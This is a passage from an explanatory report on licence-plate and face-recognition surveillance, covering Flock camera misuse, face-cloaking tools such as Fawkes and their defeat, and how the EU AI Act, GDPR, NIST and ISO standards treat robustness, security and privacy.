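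Sharing also makes it hard for one department to protect its residents. The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, responded to misuse by cutting staff access from 124 people to 24. But if each of the 2,000 agencies that could search Alpharetta's records had 24 users, 48,000 people could search them.

In August Flock began requiring police customers to use a tool that flags unusual searches and announced plans to require a case code for most searches, according to Police1's *Flock cuts 28% of its workforce, plans new safeguards against misuse*. The tool flagged the Kentucky officer, but not until three months after his last known search. A case code would make it harder to invent a false reason for a search if the software checked the code against real cases.

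Flock has also made outside scrutiny harder. The alleged victims in Milwaukee and Stow discovered the searches on public websites that let people look up their own plates. The Milwaukee site used audit logs released by police departments. Flock has since removed identifying details from these logs, including who searched and for what. Removing them can protect privacy, since a published log can reveal whom the police are investigating. But Urban Milwaukee points out that the officer's alleged searches would stay hidden today, so victims now depend on Flock's tool and on the departments whose staff it monitors.

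The company also advised customers in August to keep plate data for seven days instead of 30. Doing so leaves about a quarter as many records to search or steal at any moment. It protects well against someone who looks up a plate once, but poorly against an officer who searches every day and writes down the results. The next section covers state deletion laws, which vary widely.

### The police case for the network

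Police chiefs argue that a few officers' crimes are not a reason to give up a useful tool. Shively's chief, Andre Bottoms, said after the arrest that the cameras had helped recover hundreds of stolen vehicles, identify a missing child and investigate killings. The mayor of Dunwoody, Georgia, an early customer, credits Flock with reducing the city's crime rate, but she also had the contract rewritten because she worried about how many agencies could see its data. Flock advertises that it assisted with 20 per cent of the cases cleared in 2025, according to The New Republic's *They Voted to Get Rid of Flock Cameras*.

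These claims are plausible but hard to assess. A case counts as "assisted" even if the police would have solved it anyway, and one city's crime rate can fall for many reasons. A fair test would compare similar cities with and without the cameras.

Critics' figures have problems too. SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* reports that Oakland's 293 readers recorded more than 638 million plates in 2025 and flagged hardly any crimes. But the alert rate counts only live alerts, and detectives also search old records after a crime, when a single sighting may matter. The Oakland figure does show that nearly all the records concern people who weren't suspected of anything.

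### How a photograph can mislead a face recogniser

Someone who posts photographs online usually can't tell who is copying them. Companies such as Clearview AI collect pictures from the web and use them to identify people in new images, including images from surveillance cameras.

*Fawkes* (2020), a free tool from the University of Chicago, was meant to protect people from unwanted facial recognition by "cloaking" their photographs before they post them. It makes small, hard-to-notice changes that move the picture's face template towards someone else's.

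Suppose, for simplicity, that a template is a single number. Alice's ordinary photographs give values near 10, Bob's near 14 and Carol's near 30. Alice cloaks her pictures so that they give values near 30, and a company stores those values under her name. A street camera later films her real face, which gives 10. The closest stored value is Bob's, so the system identifies her as Bob.

This is poisoning rather than evasion, because Alice corrupts the company's reference data and then walks past the camera with an unaltered face. She doesn't need to wear anything strange, but the attack works only if the company relies on her cloaked pictures. According to the University of Chicago's *A new tool to protect yourself against facial recognition software*, Fawkes has no effect on models built from legitimately obtained images, such as those used by police. If the police already have Alice's driving-licence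 photograph, with a value of 11, they can match her.

In its developers' tests, Fawkes gave more than 95 per cent protection against facial recognition, and 100 per cent against commercial services of the time. People downloaded it more than 500,000 times.

### Why a released photograph can't keep up

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argue that cloaking was bound to fail because the user has to act first. The user chooses a cloak and posts the picture. Once the company has copied it, the user can't change that copy, but the company can choose any recogniser, including one invented years later. Faces change slowly, so a picture taken at 20 can still identify a person at 30.

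They tested this with more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, one celebrity cloaked all the photographs that the imaginary company would collect. Cloaking worked against an ordinary recogniser called WebFace, which failed to identify unprotected people 8 per cent of the time and cloaked people 55 to 77 per cent of the time, depending on the tool.

They then tested how the company could respond. Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, were open to the public, so the company could use them to cloak other people's photographs and train its model to give the cloaked and original versions similar templates. After this training, the cloaked celebrities were no harder to identify than anyone else. A separate model could tell cloaked photographs from ordinary ones with 99.8 per cent precision, so cloaking might itself draw attention to people who were trying to hide.

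A company that knew nothing about cloaking could still defeat it by waiting for newer face recognisers. The first version of Fawkes, released in July 2020, substantially affected only the model it was designed to fool. An update in April 2021 defeated several recognisers but failed against MagFace, which had come out the month before. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a face recogniser that the researchers adapted from CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI.

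Updating the tool didn't protect earlier users. On its own, the new cloak could defeat one recogniser every time. But when half of a person's photographs carried the old cloak and half the new one, that recogniser failed only 6 per cent of the time, because the old pictures were enough for it to identify the person. A single uncloaked photograph also greatly weakened the protection, for the same reason as the driving-licence picture in the example. Most adults already have uncloaked pictures online, perhaps posted by friends.

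Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that the company could resist the cloaks without the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. They ran an accurate recogniser first and a robust one only when the first had low confidence. Fewer than 2 per cent of ordinary images needed both, and overall accuracy was at least as good as before. The task is easier than adversarial training because the robust model only has to handle a cloak that already exists, not an attacker who studies the model and adapts.

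The experiments used tidy, labelled photographs and one cloaking user at a time, which may have made the company's job easier than it would be in practice. Ben Zhao, one of Fawkes's developers, expected only short-term countermeasures and told UChicago CS that image-modification tools would keep a significant role in the long run. Better tools may well protect new photographs from current recognisers, but the user needs protection for as long as the company keeps the picture. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warn that cloaking can leave people worse off if it persuades them to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

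A person who alters their appearance to fool a camera system has the advantage of moving second, because they can choose a new pattern whenever the operator's detector defeats the old one. They lose this advantage if the operator keeps the footage, since it can be searched later with a newer detector. A deletion rule therefore makes a pattern more useful. If footage must be deleted after seven days, the pattern has to fool only the software available that week.

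### Other protective attacks

In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) survey five families of methods that turn attacks on vision models into protection for image owners. These are face cloaks, changes that make images useless for training, changes that disrupt AI editing or imitation, puzzles that keep bots off websites, and hidden marks that help prove where an image came from. They call the owner the "protector" and the operator of the unwanted system the "adversary", reversing the usual roles.

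Testing against a white-box attacker shows how a company's defence holds up in the worst case, but a face cloak's worst case is a user who knows nothing about the recogniser. A cloak that works only with white-box access is of little use to a person who can't inspect Clearview AI's software.

Newer face-protection methods include digital make-up, wearable patterns and a camera that obscures identity before it stores an image. Some are reversible, so a trusted person with a key can recover the original face, but so can anyone who steals the key. Ordinary processing, such as compression by websites or software that restores blurry faces, may also remove protective changes to a picture without anyone intending it.

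Zhang and colleagues find that researchers still test most protections against opponents who don't adapt, or adapt only weakly. Evidence from outside the laboratory is scarce. Of the 48 methods they list for making images useless as training data, they report tests on outside systems or users for only three. Newer methods also have to deal with models that do more than match faces. A vision-language model might work out where someone lives from a photo's background, even if the cloak hides who they are.

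The survey is nevertheless more optimistic than Radiya-Dixit and colleagues. It argues that protective attacks will stay relevant because every generation of models has had some weakness that people don't share. Both positions can be right. CLIP resisted the old cloaks but was still vulnerable to new ones, so a user can expect to find some way to fool next year's recogniser. However, the user can't apply it to a picture that a company has already copied. The continuing weakness of vision models therefore helps people who want to avoid being recognised in future more than people worried about old photographs.

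### When a more robust detector means less privacy

If Flock retrained its detector so that Swearingen's wrap had no effect, the detector would be better by the usual measure, and police could find a stolen car whose thief had wrapped it. The change would also expose a driver hiding from an abusive officer, or someone going to a protest. Swearingen says he started the project partly because he was concerned about cameras tracking him at a protest.

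The detector can't distinguish criminals who wrap their cars in adversarial patterns from drivers who only want privacy, so the value of making it more robust depends on who uses the patterns. If 10 of every 1,000 wrapped cars belonged to criminals, raising the detection rate from 50 to 90 per cent would catch four more criminals and record 396 more privacy-seeking drivers. If most belonged to criminals, most of the additional detections would be of criminals, but the detector's robust-accuracy score would be the same.

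Some improvements in the vision model help both the operator and the people it films. Engadget reports that police held a couple at gunpoint, in front of their three-year-old granddaughter, after a Flock camera confused the letter O with a zero on a number plate. A more accurate reader would have protected that family. Other drivers also benefit when a camera can cope with dirt, glare and similar characters. The two sides' interests conflict when the model is made to resist deliberate changes by people who don't want to be found. Stronger security on the cameras and servers mostly serves both sides, though it also makes it harder for outsiders to discover what the cameras record, as hackers did when they showed that Flock's plate readers detect people.

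Patterns and cloaks are poor substitutes for limiting what the operator can do. They protect only people who know about them and can afford them, they may stop working without warning, and a wrapped car or an altered face can attract attention. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation rather than better cloaks. Zhang and colleagues in effect reply that the law usually acts after misuse has happened, while the owner of a picture can alter it before releasing it.

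So far, political pressure has done much more than adversarial patterns to reduce what Flock records. The civil-rights group Secure Justice counted about 300 state and local governments that cancelled or declined to renew contracts with the company in 2026. In New Hanover County, North Carolina, commissioners voted 4–0 in September to end the county's contract, and the sheriff's office disconnected its devices from the national network and switched them off. Every driver there gained some privacy, but the police lost a tool that might have helped them find a missing child.

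## How do laws and standards divide the three?

New Hanover County's commissioners could switch off cameras only in their own county, while laws and technical standards apply more widely. Most of these laws and standards cover only one or two of the three goals, and they divide the goals differently. The EU's AI Act, for example, uses "robustness" to mean resistance to the kind of failure that research on adversarial robustness leaves out.

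### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties, short of a ban, on "high-risk" systems. Some are products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices, or safety parts of such products. Others are used in eight listed areas, including biometrics and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*.

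*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but sets no minimum score for any of these. Paragraph 4 covers robustness, and requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings. Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity, and requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The attacks it lists include data and model poisoning, adversarial examples and confidentiality attacks.

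The Act treats a camera's misreading of a sign as a robustness problem if heavy rain caused it and as a cybersecurity problem if a sticker did. A supplier that quotes a robust accuracy of 75 per cent under adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255 is therefore offering evidence on cybersecurity, which paragraph 5 covers, but not on robustness as defined in paragraph 4.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, trace this division to the Commission's first draft of the Act. Earlier EU guidelines had treated resistance to attacks as part of robustness, and one of the Act's introductory recitals still does. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act uses a different division, because its definition of a cyber threat includes accidents. This matters because a certificate under that law can count as proof of cybersecurity under the AI Act.

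Nolte and colleagues also note that the Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to accidents but only "resilient" to attacks. They conclude that the Act is slightly stricter about accidents, perhaps because a supplier has more control over its own faults than over attackers. This fits the wording but is odd for a face check, whose main purpose is to keep impostors out.

Paragraph 5 also fits some security failures badly. A manager or police officer with a valid password is not an unauthorised third party, and someone who copies a face database doesn't alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Nolte and colleagues read the paragraph more broadly, as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability in general, but it mentions confidentiality only in its list of attacks on "AI specific vulnerabilities".

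They propose that a vulnerability is AI-specific if replacing the AI model with hand-written rules would remove it. The weakness that lets patterned glasses fool a face-recognition lock meets this test, but the flaw that let a QR code open ZKTeco's doors doesn't, because the QR code never reached the model. Such a flaw would still come under the paragraph's general duty to resist attacks on "system vulnerabilities".

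The Act applies to whole systems, while most robustness research tests models. Nolte and colleagues argue that suppliers must assess each component separately and then combine the results. Combining them is difficult because, as the stop-sign simulations showed, a detector's failure rate poorly predicts what the car will do.

### Which cameras does Article 15 cover, and when?

Article 15 does not yet apply because a 2026 amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products.

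Systems already on the market by then have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. A shop could install face recognition in November 2027 and use it for years without the system having to meet Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so an identical system sold to a police force would have to meet Article 15 by that date.

Article 15 doesn't cover many of the cameras discussed in earlier sections. The Act's list of high-risk biometric uses excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a typical bank's face check. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* shows, Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to products under certain older safety laws, including motor vehicles. Instead, the Commission has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The 2026 amendment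 moved machinery into the same group, so Article 15 no longer applies directly to the camera on a factory robot.

A system may be high-risk and still not be subject to Article 15. According to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's draft guidance treats lane assistance in vehicles as a safety component, which is one of the conditions for being high-risk.

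### The missing European standards

Article 15 is too general for an engineer to test against, so the EU relies on technical standards for the details. If a supplier follows a "harmonised" standard, regulators presume that its system meets the matching legal requirement.

Most of these standards don't exist yet. The Commission requested them in 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). In October 2025 the two bodies responsible, CEN and CENELEC (2025), adopted emergency measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A year later, only a standard on quality management had been published. The amending law, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes part of the extra burden on companies to the late standards.

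Work on robustness is far behind. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards body, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for a separate robustness standard and for one on accuracy. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg, also lists a draft on evaluating the accuracy of computer-vision systems. On 27 November the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how the standards are developed.

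The cybersecurity standard is further along. The May 2026 draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has separate requirements for poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and it classes membership inference as a confidentiality attack. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which would exclude a mask or a large printed command. But its definitions of model evasion and indirect prompt injection are broad enough to cover both, so a lot will depend on which attacks suppliers choose to test.

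The draft leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so a maker of face-recognition terminals could follow it and still ship them with a default password of zero. Suppliers may replace a technique that isn't "reasonably attainable" with another measure if they justify the choice in their documentation. This flexibility is sensible because so many published defences have failed, but two systems that follow the standard could differ greatly in how well they resist attack.

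### Data-protection law

The AI Act barely changes the EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Three GDPR articles matter most for cameras.

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A photograph of a face counts as biometric data only when software turns it into a template that can identify someone. Article 25 requires data protection "by design and by default", so an operator has to build the system to collect, keep and share no more data than its purpose requires. Article 32 requires security suited to the risk, against accidents as well as attacks. It also requires operators to ensure that staff use personal data only as instructed, so unlike the AI Act's cybersecurity paragraph, it covers the manager with the door log.

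A system could therefore satisfy Article 15 and still process faces unlawfully. Suppose a supermarket installs cameras in 2028 that compare every customer with a list of banned shoplifters. The matcher works in poor light, resists patterned glasses and leaks nothing about its training images. But customers don't give explicit consent by walking through the door, so unless some law authorises the scanning, each template the system makes of a customer's face is illegal. In 2021 Spain's data-protection authority fined the supermarket chain Mercadona about €2.5 million over a similar system that scanned everyone entering some of its shops to find people courts had barred.

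The 2026 amendment widens one permission, so that suppliers and operators may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. A supplier might rely on this permission to check whether its matcher works equally well for different ethnic groups, but the permission wouldn't make the supermarket's scanning legal.

The GDPR may also apply to a trained model. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, concluded that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting those data is insignificant. A membership-inference test before release is useful legal evidence as well as a technical check, though a low average success rate might not be enough to show that the model is anonymous.

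European police forces mostly follow a separate directive, which allows biometric identification only where strictly necessary. The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, and rules for number-plate readers vary from state to state. New Hampshire makes police delete most plate records within three minutes. Georgia lets them keep records for up to 30 months, so an officer there could look up where a former partner drove two years ago.

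### NIST's framework and the ISO/IEC standards

NIST's voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with "secure and resilient" and "privacy-enhanced" as separate items. Robustness comes under "valid and reliable" and means that a system keeps performing well in a variety of circumstances. Adversarial examples and poisoning come under security. This division is close to the AI Act's, but it uses "robustness" more narrowly than NIST's own attack taxonomy does. Unlike Article 15, the framework puts privacy on the same list, so a company working through it has to consider the people filmed, though the company still decides how much risk to accept.

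The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, whose European edition is CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), gives background on existing methods. Part 2, whose planned European edition is CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)*, explains how to select and apply formal methods, which prove that a network has a certain property, much like the certificates described earlier. Part 3, on statistical methods, was still a draft in February 2026 (ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026)). The series can help engineers test a sign detector, but it doesn't cover the car's tracking or brakes.

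Two other ISO/IEC documents cover security and privacy separately. ISO/IEC 27090 gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. It was still a draft in May 2026, when the European cybersecurity draft used its definition of data poisoning. ISO/IEC 27091, which was a draft in 2025, gives guidance on privacy risks over an AI system's life. Membership inference is relevant to both because the attacker breaks confidentiality and may learn something private about a person.

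### Road vehicles

Carmakers have separate standards for accidents and attacks. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as an unusual arrangement of cones, and try to reduce the number they don't know about. Waymo's failures in construction zones are typical examples. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats.

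UN Regulation 155 covers those threats and is binding in the EU, where it has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States does not apply it. Manufacturers must have a certified process for managing cybersecurity and assess the risks to each type of vehicle. An annex lists threats to consider, mostly hacked servers, messages, software and hardware. The list includes tampering with a sensor by holding a magnet near it, but not altering road signs. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so a known sticker attack could qualify.

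ISO/SAE 21434, the engineering standard behind the risk scores in the first section, helps manufacturers carry out this assessment. Engineers use it to rate possible harm to road users in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. They can therefore use it to assess the theft of footage from a car's interior camera as well as an attack on the brakes.

A manufacturer's safety and security engineers could both set aside altered road signs, the safety engineers because an attacker is involved and the security engineers because nobody has touched the vehicle. The manufacturer can avoid this by making one team responsible for everything that could make the car misread a sign.

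### Liveness tests

ISO/IEC 30107-3 describes how to test whether a biometric system detects presentation attacks. A laboratory shows the system several types of fake, such as printed photographs and silicone masks, and reports the share of each type that the system accepts as genuine. It also reports how often the system rejects real users. Reporting each type separately shows weaknesses that an overall average could obscure. If a system rejects all of 200 photographs but accepts 30 of 100 masks, its overall acceptance rate for fakes is 10 per cent, but the laboratory has to report the 30 per cent rate for masks.

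The standard sets no pass mark and doesn't specify which fakes a laboratory must try, so a system could be validly certified without being tested against a video-game character. Even if none of 150 masks succeeds in a test, the true success rate could still be about 2 per cent, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

Injection attacks, such as the Chinese tax fraudsters' use of a virtual camera, are outside its scope. CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification published in 2024, covers them. Neither document covers the security of stored face templates or whether the operator may lawfully collect them.

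The table applies each instrument to three cases. In the first, stickers make a car miss a stop sign. In the second, an intruder downloads faces from a badly configured server. In the third, an attacker works out that a patient's eye scan was used to train a diagnostic model.

| Instrument | Altered road sign | Leaked face database | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Cybersecurity, but not directly applicable to cars | Cybersecurity on a broad reading; outside the draft standard | Cybersecurity, as a confidentiality attack |
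| GDPR | Outside, unless personal data are involved | Security of processing; possible duty to report the breach | Security and design duties; evidence on whether the model is anonymous |
| NIST framework | Secure and resilient | Secure and resilient; privacy-enhanced | Privacy-enhanced; secure and resilient |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Can test the detector, not the car | Outside | Outside |
| ISO/IEC 27090 (draft) | AI security threat | Mostly left to ordinary security standards | AI security threat |
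| ISO/IEC 27091 (draft) | Outside | Privacy risk, if an AI system holds the faces | Privacy risk |
| ISO 21448 | Outside if deliberate; a snow-covered sign is inside | Outside | Outside |
| UN Regulation 155 | Possible "other relevant risk" | Only for vehicle-related data | Not specifically addressed |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | A possible attack to rate | Only if a vehicle's systems expose the faces | Outside for a medical model |
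| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | Outside | Outside, though it can test masks made from the stolen faces | Outside |
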